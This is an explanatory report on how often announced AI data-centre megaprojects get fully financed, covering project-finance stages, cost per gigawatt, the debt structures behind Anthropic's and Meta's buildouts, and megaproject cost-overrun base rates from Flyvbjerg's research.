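# Do announced AI infrastructure megaprojects get fully financed? Base rates for funding shortfalls in large compute buildouts

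## From announcement to working computers: the stages and the money

An AI data centre is a group of buildings filled with specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The industry measures its size in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Technology companies have announced sites of several gigawatts each. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partners initially announced $500 billion of spending on their Stargate programme. Many such announcements came before the sponsors had the money, the power or the permits, so it is unclear how much of the announced capacity will be financed and built.

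Whether announced projects get fully financed matters to anyone forecasting AI, because more computing power has driven much of the field's progress, as Epoch AI observes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A forecast of what AI will do in 2030 therefore depends partly on an estimate of how many chips will be running by then, and much of that capacity is still only planned. In late 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with room for a total of 15.7 GW of computing equipment, including 1.25 GW at the largest site. Epoch AI estimates that the list covers a little under half of the world's AI computing. For US data centres of every kind, Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) gives about 50 GW installed and 36 GW under construction, compared with as much as 200 GW announced or planned for 2026 to 2032.

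### One campus, from press release to running chips

On a hypothetical campus with 1 GW of servers, a developer puts up the buildings, a cloud company leases them and installs the chips, and an AI company rents the computers. In practice, some of these steps overlap or happen in a different order.

The press release gives an announced figure, in dollars or gigawatts, but it isn't binding, and any company named in it can still withdraw with no consequence beyond embarrassment.

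Then the developer needs land. Most independent developers buy it through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* explains that the SPV keeps the project's liabilities away from the developer's other business and gives lenders clean collateral. At this point only the developer and its early backers have money at risk. Such backers are hard to find, and Bisnow's *Despite Booming Demand, Data Center Developers Face Difficulty Landing Early-Stage Financing* describes the land and power phase as a project's riskiest. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the cash may come from private credit (loans that investment funds negotiate directly with the borrower) or from preferred equity.

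The developer also asks the local utility for a grid connection. This request comes before any supply contract, and many requests in grid queues will never lead to a connection. Foley & Lardner's lawyers warn that even a letter of intent from the utility typically doesn't satisfy a construction lender. The developer takes on a serious obligation when it signs a contract for the power. Under the "take-or-pay" terms that Orrick (2025) describes, the customer pays for all or a set percentage of the contracted capacity, whether or not it uses the electricity.

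Meanwhile, the developer and the cloud company may sign a letter of intent, which records only what both hope to agree later. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). About four months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the sum was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore relayed a Financial Times report that a $30 billion investment would replace the original plan.

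The lease is the first document that firmly binds the tenant, often for 15 to 20 years. But the cloud company generally owes no rent until the developer delivers halls that pass their acceptance tests, and the lease may allow it to leave early. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, used to be able to leave at will by paying part of the rent. DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) reports several cases that year of tenants ending or withdrawing from major leases. Peter Bergan, a property lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive that such clauses were starting to disappear by late summer 2026, because lenders do not want to fund a building whose tenant might be gone 18 months later. If this one lawyer's experience is typical, a lease from 2026 is better evidence of a real project than one from 2025.

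A campus needs permits from officials who have made no commitment to it. In April 2026 the Oklahoma City council passed an emergency moratorium on applications for new data centres. A moratorium that comes at the wrong time leaves a developer with land, and perhaps a tenant, but unable to build.

If the permits arrive, the sponsor takes its final investment decision, formally approving the project and starting to spend the main budget. This is the decisive step for a hyperscaler that builds for its own use and pays from its own profits, and it needs no lender. The hyperscaler can still reverse the decision, but it loses what it has already spent or signed for. Fewer projects are now funded this way. The big technology companies used to pay for most investment out of operating cash flow, but *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that the scale of AI spending is pushing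 them towards debt.

The imaginary developer needs lenders. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) explains that before lenders provide any money, they expect to see the lease, a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price, an appraisal, and engineering and environmental reports. Financial close comes when the parties have signed every loan and equity contract and the project can draw money. The campus then has committed capital, which is money that lenders and investors are legally required to provide as long as the project meets their conditions. The funding shortfall is any money the campus still needs beyond that committed capital.

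Lenders release the money in stages. In 2026 investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They are paying it out in about 16 installments as racks of chips arrive, and Epoch AI estimates that they will have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. A long delay in deliveries would also delay the payments.

Construction comes next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that its sites took from 1 to 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to 1 GW of power, though the shortest time was the builder's own projection. During construction, the developer owes money to its contractors and lenders, and cannot leave without losing its own stake. Work can still stop, as it did when the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

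Finally the utility switches on the power, the halls pass their tests a few at a time, and the cloud company starts paying rent. The developer can then replace its construction loan, which typically runs for three to five years, with cheaper long-term debt. The chips are a separate purchase, often with their own loans. The campus adds no computing capacity until the cloud company has installed them and turned them on.

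### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware, and the rest covers land, the building, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labour. Nvidia has given investors a higher figure of $50–60 billion per GW (Hong 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance economist, estimates $8.2 billion for a 200 MW campus, which scales to $41 billion per GW. His estimate consists of $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for substations and grid work, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

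Part of the disagreement is about which power a gigawatt measures. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power to get the power of all the computing equipment (IT power), and cooling and other overheads add roughly another 30%. A campus with 1 GW of servers therefore needs nearly 1.5 GW in total. Spreading $44 billion over 1.5 GW gives about $30 billion per GW of site power, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The group's current model has $38 billion per GW of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The change of unit explains almost all of the difference from the earlier $44 billion, since dividing that figure by 1.14 gives about $38.6 billion.

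Most of the remaining gap comes from the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, use only 70% of the campus's capacity and cost $40 million per megawatt. If they used all of it, his total would rise to $10.6 billion, or $53 billion per GW, which is within Nvidia's range. The broker Bernstein, which estimates $35 billion per GW in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), thinks Nvidia is also anticipating more expensive chips. The server maker Foxconn has since estimated that a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems would cost up to $47 billion per GW, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

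Nvidia's plans for a campus in Ohio provide a check on the cost per GW. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia expects $150–200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips on 4.25 GW, or $35–47 billion per GW. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per GW for construction gives a total of $47–59 billion per GW.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon's Custom AI Chips* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a hyperscaler spends twice as much on a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as on a gigawatt of chips designed by Google or Amazon. Outside customers may not get that saving. Anthropic's $34.5 billion covers only TPU racks, not the building that will house them.

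A headline figure far below all of these probably excludes the chips. The figure for Meta's Hyperion campus is about $30 billion for about 2 GW, or $15 billion per GW, which is close to Epoch AI's allowance for everything except computing hardware. The chips also need replacing. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, upkeep, taxes and purchase costs spread over the equipment's life. This rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

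### Borrowing against a single campus

Project finance means lending against one project's future income, whereas with an ordinary corporate loan the whole business owes the money. The SPV borrows and uses the rent to repay the loan. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the campus but have little or no claim on the parent company, so they study the tenant and the lease more closely than the developer's other assets. They often lend 70 to 80% of the value of the buildings and power equipment.

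Meta took this further at Hyperion. It sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, roughly 90% of the cost. The rating agency Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Ratings measure the risk of default and start at AAA. A+ is well above BBB−, the lowest rating a bond can have before it is considered a high-yield or junk bond, which pays more interest because default is more likely. Yet Meta can leave at the end of any of five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029. Lenders accepted this because Meta promised that if it leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, it will pay the difference. The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the venture pays at least one percentage point more interest than Meta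 would have paid on its own bonds.

AI companies cannot borrow on such terms on their own. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026. They rely on backstops, which are promises by a financially stronger company to cover specified payments or losses if the main payer defaults. In Anthropic's TPU deal, the chip designer Broadcom backstops $30 billion of the debt. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. The difference somewhat overstates the value of the backstop, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

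A backstop provides cash only if something goes wrong, and it may not yet be in force when the builders need to be paid. Nvidia has capped its obligation for the Ohio campus at $105 billion, after considering about $250 billion. The backstop covers defined parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments and a minimum value for the site, and it takes effect in phases as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030. Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer company that rents out AI chips and usually borrows heavily to buy them), has similar support from Google at the Lake Mariner site in New York. That support starts only when each lease does, so the developer, TeraWulf, had to promise lenders that it would fund the completion of the buildings.

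### How one campus becomes four

The Ohio campus also has several reported sizes. Nvidia (2026) describes at least 10 GW of new power generation, 8 GW of computing for OpenAI, and 4.25 GW with Nvidia's support so far. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028. These figures are compatible, but any of them could be mistakenly recorded as the size of the project. Nvidia also includes its chip sales there in a wider "opportunity" of roughly $600 billion from OpenAI through 2030, so adding the campus to that total would count those sales twice.

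In the imaginary campus example, the AI company agrees to pay the cloud company $10 billion a year for five years. That price is invented, but the other costs come from Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate.

| Company | What it reports | Dollars | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pipeline of buildings, land and power | $14 billion | 1 |
| Cloud company | Contract backlog | $50 billion | 1 |
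| AI company | "Commitment" to buy computing | $50 billion | 1 |
| Chip maker | Expected sales | $30 billion | 1 |
| **Sum of the headlines** | | **$144 billion** | **4** |
| **Actual campus** | | **$44 billion** | **1** |

None of the four companies has misstated anything. The cloud company's backlog and the AI company's commitment are the same contract, and payments under it will eventually repay what the developer and the cloud company spend on buildings and chips. But all four figures depend on the AI company's ability to pay. If it cannot, the cloud company loses its backlog and may cancel its chip order, and the developer may not receive its rent. Four announcements about one campus are therefore much weaker evidence than four announcements about separate campuses.

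### Four ways to fall short

Some campuses never get financed. The developer loses its land costs and fees, and no computing capacity ever appears.

Other projects get their financing late. They eventually deliver the full gigawatt, but after the promised year, so a forecast for that year was wrong. A late opening does not by itself show that money was short, because delays can have other causes, such as a slow grid connection.

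A campus may also end up smaller than its sponsor announced. The Ohio project could shrink even if no one cancels anything, because Nvidia has only an option on the remaining 3.75 GW, and OpenAI says growth beyond the first 0.8 GW will require new power plants and transmission lines.

The most expensive failure is a campus that is abandoned after lenders have financed it. Tenant departures in 2025 left some developers with unoccupied buildings and increased their lenders' exposure, according to DLA Piper. Another tenant can still put an empty building to use. One would probably have done so in mid-2026, when the property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main US markets at 1.4%, but in a slump the building might stand empty for years.

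Each outcome has its own base rate, which is how often it occurred in a defined group of past cases (the reference class). Confusing these rates can change a forecast severalfold. In a hypothetical group of ten 1 GW campuses due by the end of 2028, four never find financing. Two find it late and open in 2030, two open on time at half size, one runs out of tenants halfway through construction and closes permanently, and one opens as announced. Lenders finance six of the ten, or 60%. The realisation rate, which is the share of announced gigawatts operating by a stated date, is 20% at the end of 2028 and 40% at the end of 2030.

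## The view that strong buyers will find the money

On this view, lenders will finance a frontier data centre as long as a fast-growing AI company has agreed to rent it and a richer company will share the risk. Campbell Hutcheson makes the fullest case for it in Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic, which concludes that a shortage of money probably won't hold back frontier computing over the next few years. A lack of power, permits or chips could still stop a funded project, so this conclusion doesn't imply that every announced gigawatt will get built. The research firm SemiAnalysis is similarly optimistic about construction, claiming that serious projects are on time.

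In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then below $9 billion, so it could not have paid out of profits. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the buildout, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings. Supporters of this view argue that if lenders would finance a buildout this large for a company with such a short record, they should finance larger ones for AI companies that keep growing.

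### How a supplier's credit becomes a loan

Insurers, banks and private credit funds manage large sums and look for predictable returns. A young AI company can't show them decades of steady profits, but it can sign a lease that fixes what it will pay and when. A special purpose vehicle can then borrow against that lease, with the chips or the building as collateral.

Used AI chips are risky collateral, though, since newer ones may have made them much less valuable by the time anyone has to sell. So a supplier with stronger finances provides a backstop. The supplier puts up no cash at the start and benefits because the loan pays for equipment it sells or helped design. Van Nieuwerburgh says AI labs that get their computing through the big cloud companies are "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness", and Anthropic's suppliers provide a similar service.

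### The chip loan

In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo led the chip financing, together with the investment firm Blackstone and a group of banks. The borrower, a vehicle called AI XPV Platform, buys racks of Google's TPU chips, totaling more than 1 GW, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The $34.5 billion of debt is split into three tranches, groups of notes with different rights to the same pool of money.

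| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom pays them any shortfall. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 investors would receive all of it plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

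In its quarterly report, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of notes it supports. The difference may never matter, because the backstop grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic will probably have paid off some early racks before the last ones are delivered.

The lead investors kept only about half of this debt and other investors took the rest, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Quartz (2026). This is evidence for the optimistic view, because two enthusiastic firms could not finance the whole industry on their own.

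### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

The B investors matter to Epoch AI's argument because no one has promised to rescue them. They lent $4.5 billion against Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks, which shows that some institutions will take Anthropic's risk directly if they earn 8.5%.

Broadcom's separate agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent gives a second price for that risk. The notes pay 9%, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% rate is close to the earlier one, but the terms differ. Broadcom may be able to convert its notes into Anthropic shares, which makes a lower rate acceptable. But the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and a lender would normally want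 a higher rate for that.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B notes as an upper bound on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to the A2 investors, because the B investors are also repaid last. On the $24 billion of A2 notes, that gap would come to $660 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, since its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was $11.6 billion, according to its stock-market listing prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

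The rates don't show whether lenders would have supplied the other $30 billion without Broadcom's support. The B notes set a price for $4.5 billion of unsupported debt. Selling nearly eight times as much might have required a far higher rate, or there might not have been enough buyers at any rate. For forecasting funding shortfalls, the amount lenders would supply matters more than the rate they would charge, and this deal leaves that amount unknown.

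### The five buildings

Anthropic gets space for the racks through Fluidstack. At each of five sites, a project company borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which leases it to Anthropic. Google supports the rent that Fluidstack owes. Epoch AI lists the capacity and debt at each site, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Site | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
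|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| **Total** | **1,428 MW** | **$15.2 billion** | **$10.6 million** |

In Epoch AI's cost model, everything except servers and networks costs about $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, the loans cover nearly 90% of the cost of the five sites together, but only about two-thirds of the cost of the first three. Either River Bend and Meridian Arc are unusually expensive, or lenders there financed a larger share. The sponsors of the first three sites presumably have to raise a good deal of money elsewhere, and the debt total doesn't show whether they have.

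At Lake Mariner, for example, Fluidstack has signed an initial ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the developer. Despite this support, the debt pays 7.75%, well above the rate on the A2 chip notes. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise. That seems right, since the promise doesn't cover the period before each lease begins.

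The two financings may not match in size. The buildings have room for 1.43 GW, but the sponsors describe the chip deal only as "more than" 1 GW, so Anthropic may need another loan to fill the buildings. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company's prospectus describes a strategy of securing buildings early and "deferring larger accelerator investments". A forecaster who counts a building as computing capacity once its construction loan closes could therefore include space for chips that nobody has yet paid for.

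### Hyperion, where the tenant has its own credit

Meta's own commitments were enough to finance Hyperion without a supplier's backing. Blue Owl paid $2.5 billion for 80% of the project, which implied that Meta's remaining 20% was worth about $0.6 billion, or roughly 2% of the $30 billion cost. Lenders supplied most of the rest of the money.

The debt yields 6.58%, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the structure will cost more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the bond compared with borrowing in Meta's own name. Because Meta could have raised the money more cheaply itself, Hyperion is an easy case for the optimistic view. It shows how large a share of a project lenders will fund when a highly rated tenant guarantees the value of the site, but it is weak evidence about developers without such a tenant.

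The chips are probably extra. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per GW for servers and networks, equipping 2 GW would cost about $52 billion. Meta can probably cover that from its profits and ordinary borrowing. But even the strongest tenants have large outstanding commitments. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the rating agency Moody's counts about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

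### One company, chosen after it succeeded

Anthropic makes a good case study partly because it raised the money. If another lab had announced $50 billion and failed to raise it, there would be no tranches or interest rates to analyse. One success shows that such financing is possible, but we can't estimate a base rate from it.

Epoch AI anticipates part of this objection. It argues that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue took off, so lenders were betting on a much smaller company. The dates only partly support this. Annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times the level at the end of 2025, and Broadcom dates the chip arrangement, which accounts for about 70% of the debt, to 8 June. Negotiations had probably been going on for months, and some of the building loans may be older. Even so, the investors who signed in June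 knew about the fivefold growth and could have refused if it had not happened. Most of the debt therefore shows what investors will lend to a company whose sales have just multiplied, and is weaker evidence of what they would lend to one with $9 billion of revenue and ordinary growth.

A fairer test came after the study appeared. Epoch AI had predicted that later deals could become larger and cheaper if the first ones performed as expected. On 26 October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for more Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease, with deliveries starting in 2027. The financing is 1.8 times the size of the June deal and was announced in an autumn when the bond market was under strain. The lenders did not publish interest rates, so we cannot tell whether the borrowing was cheaper. The deal also came too early to reflect much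 of a payment record, because the first racks had begun to arrive only that summer.

In August, Broadcom was reportedly seeking up to $100 billion in debt (Deutscher, 2026, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*). If the October deal came out of that search, Broadcom raised less than two-thirds of the maximum, but the two may be separate.

### Money with conditions attached

The chip lenders pay only as racks arrive, so the money they have committed is not yet spent. Apollo (2026) calls it "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule". A supporter of the optimistic view could fairly call this staging a strength. Lenders are never owed much more than the value of the equipment they could seize, which is one reason they will commit so much. The commitment is therefore good evidence that the racks have funding, but not of when they will be running.

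Other conditions depend on how well Anthropic is doing. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, adds that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and restrict its use of Broadcom's $42 billion. Both terms protect the suppliers, but they also mean that Anthropic's funding could shrink in a bad year, when a shortfall would be most likely.

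A bad year could come quickly, because Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. The lenders hold a five-year lease, but the rent depends on revenue from customers who can mostly leave much sooner.

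Anthropic looks able to pay what it owes for the next year or so. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the company has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. This strongly supports the near-term version of Epoch AI's claim and is much better evidence than the study had in August.

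The later bills look harder to pay. The same filing projects $451.6 billion of these costs before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year on average. That yearly average is over twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, and it doesn't include staff or other expenses. The company has recently grown far faster than these costs would require, but it says in its prospectus that it expects growth to slow.

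### The same few companies behind every loan

Broadcom helps design the chips Anthropic uses, supplies the racks, backs $30 billion of the June debt and has agreed to lend up to $42 billion. In the October deal, it also supports the first-lien portion, which has the first claim on the equipment. The lenders have not disclosed the size of that portion. These exposures may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total, but each depends on Anthropic continuing to pay.

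Broadcom can carry the first backstop comfortably. The $29 billion maximum equals about eight months of its operating cash flow, which was $10.5 billion in the quarter to early May 2026. But its lenders should worry that if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to honour the guarantee just as it was losing a major source of the income behind it. Broadcom's five largest end customers already provide about 45% of its revenue, and KSL reports that Anthropic should become its biggest computing customer in 2027. Robert Leitao of the advisory firm Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there is "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

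Van Nieuwerburgh sees the same danger across the industry. Chip designers, cloud companies, AI labs and data-centre operators are now so closely tied that a fall in demand for AI could weaken the tenant, the guarantor and the value of the chips at once. A lender that treats these as three separate protections is probably overestimating how well it is protected.

The problem becomes harder at the scale its sponsors plan. Broadcom (2026) wants the platform behind the June deal to support more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. The June deal cost up to $34.5 billion per GW, so the racks alone could cost nearly $700 billion for 20 GW. If Broadcom backed the same share of the debt as in June, it would guarantee about $600 billion, or roughly 14 years of operating cash flow at its early-2026 rate. Broadcom's head of AI infrastructure partnerships, quoted by Apollo, says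 computing demand "is growing faster than traditional capital markets can accommodate". He was presenting private credit as the solution, but private lenders have mostly asked for a guarantor too.

Epoch AI's side has reasonable replies. Broadcom would never carry the full $600 billion at once, because each guarantee shrinks as the labs pay their rent. Its cash flow should also rise a lot if it meets its projections of $115 billion in AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. If the labs build a record of paying on time, lenders may accept smaller guarantees, and the B investors already accept having none. Broadcom also need not be the only guarantor, since Google supports Fluidstack's rent and Nvidia has offered OpenAI a guarantee. But the first two replies depend on AI demand continuing to grow, because both the labs' rent and Broadcom's chip sales come from that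 demand.

The evidence for this view also comes from a small group of buyers. Anthropic had very fast growth and two rich suppliers with a reason to help it. Meta had a strong credit rating and large profits. A developer with land and an announced project but no signed tenant has none of these advantages, yet its planned gigawatts can appear in the same announced totals.

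## The view that announced totals deserve a heavy discount

On this view, a forecaster should ask how similar projects turned out before considering the sponsor's plan. Many railways, dams and power stations opened late and over budget even though their plans looked as convincing as a detailed plan for a 1 GW campus may look now. In *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) apply this view to AI data centres. They conclude that only 35–50% of announced capacity arrives on its original schedule, and they call much of the rest "bragawatts". Ansar has also studied large dams with Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford professor whose records of past megaprojects (usually those costing a billion dollars or more) supply most of the evidence for this view.

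### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once planned a textbook with some colleagues, and they agreed it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member with long experience of such projects how long they usually took. The colleague couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years. The group finished eight years later.

The two-year estimate is an example of what Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the inside view in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. The group thought about its own book and the work it could foresee. Someone taking the outside view starts with the results of comparable projects and only then considers what is special about this one. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already named the underlying error the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite evidence that similar tasks took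 longer.

Part of the problem is that small risks add up. Suppose a campus needs eight approvals and deliveries, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving on time. A planner could reasonably expect any one of them to be on time, but the chance that all eight will be is only 43%.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable finished projects, works out how widely their results varied, and decides where the new project belongs in that range. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), a railway planner has to add 40% to the estimated cost to reduce the risk of an overrun to 50%.

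Sponsors tend to resist comparisons with other projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, describe planners' tendency to see their own decisions as unique. AI companies have more reason than most to think this, since no one has yet finished a data centre of several gigawatts. But they still have to buy land, connect to a grid and persuade lenders, and other industries have long records of how such work turns out.

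### What happened to past megaprojects

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that nine in ten of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, had cost more than their sponsors estimated. The average overrun was 28%. Their database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits (long extracts reprinted in Friedemann, *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*).

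In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) estimated that one in a thousand megaprojects succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits, a figure that still circulates. He multiplied three separate chances of about one in ten, which would be right only if the three outcomes were unrelated. In practice a late project usually costs more too, so projects that succeed on one measure tend to succeed on the others, and the share in the later count is five times as high.

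Average cost overruns vary widely by project type. The table combines the book's averages, as listed in Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*, with averages from Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), which covers 2,062 public investments.

| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | Part of 16,000+ | Lin |
| Wind power | 13% | Part of 16,000+ | Lin |
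| Roads | 24% | 869 | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Power plants | 36% | 100 | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Buildings | 36% | 24 | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Rail | 40% | 264 | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| IT | 73% | Part of 16,000+ | Lin |
| Dams | 96% | 243 | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Nuclear power | 120% | Part of 16,000+ | Lin |

The figure for dams is less reliable than it appears, because the text of the same paper gives 85%. A bigger problem is that neither source has a category for data centres. A forecaster could expect an overrun of 1%, 36% or 73%, depending on whether they compare a campus to a solar farm, an office building or an IT system.

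These figures also miss any cost increase between the press release and the final investment decision, because both sources measure overruns from around that decision. That increase can be large. Related Digital gave a cost of $7 billion for its Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan, in 2025, and $16 billion when it secured financing in April 2026. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports no explanation from the developer for the difference. Flyvbjerg's method would measure any overrun from the $16 billion figure, so it would leave out the earlier $9 billion increase.

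Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their data also exclude projects that never started. A forecaster can therefore use the data to learn what tends to go wrong after approval, but not to estimate how many announced campuses will reach approval.

### Why an average overrun misleads

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One in six of those projects overran by 200% on average. That group adds 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Very few projects may have had overruns close to 27%.

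Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common than on a bell curve. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), which covers 5,392 projects, goes further and finds that overruns follow a power law. The chance of an overrun therefore falls only slowly as its size increases, so one new disaster can noticeably change the average even in a large sample. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found the same mixture of ordinary and terrible results in 1,355 public-sector IT projects, where the typical project had no cost overrun but 18% went more than 25% over budget.

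In nuclear power, by contrast, large cost overruns are normal. In the book's data, 55% of nuclear projects ran at least 50% over budget, and those projects averaged 204% over.

If AI campuses resemble IT projects, most would cost roughly what their sponsors expected at approval, and a few would cost several times as much. Cutting every announcement by the same percentage would therefore be wrong for almost all of them. An average might still be good enough for forecasting a hundred medium-sized sites, but when one 10 GW campus makes up a large part of the total, its outcome alone could make the forecast wrong.

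### From overrun to funding gap

In a hypothetical $10 billion project financed with 75% debt, lenders provide $7.5 billion and the owners provide $2.5 billion. Costs then rise by 30%, to $13 billion. The lenders refuse to increase the loan because the tenant's rent usually stays the same when the building costs more, so there is no extra income to repay more debt.

The owners now have to find another $3 billion, and the project has a funding shortfall of that amount until they do. Their total contribution would rise from $2.5 billion to $5.5 billion, a 120% increase caused by a 30% overrun.

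In general, the percentage increase in the owners' contribution is the overrun divided by the share of the budget that they originally funded. Here that is 30% ÷ 0.25 = 120%. More debt makes the same overrun harder to absorb:

| Debt share of original budget | Owners' original contribution | Extra money needed | Increase for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $3 billion | 30% |
| 50% | $5 billion | $3 billion | 60% |
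| 75% | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | 120% |
| 90% | $1 billion | $3 billion | 300% |

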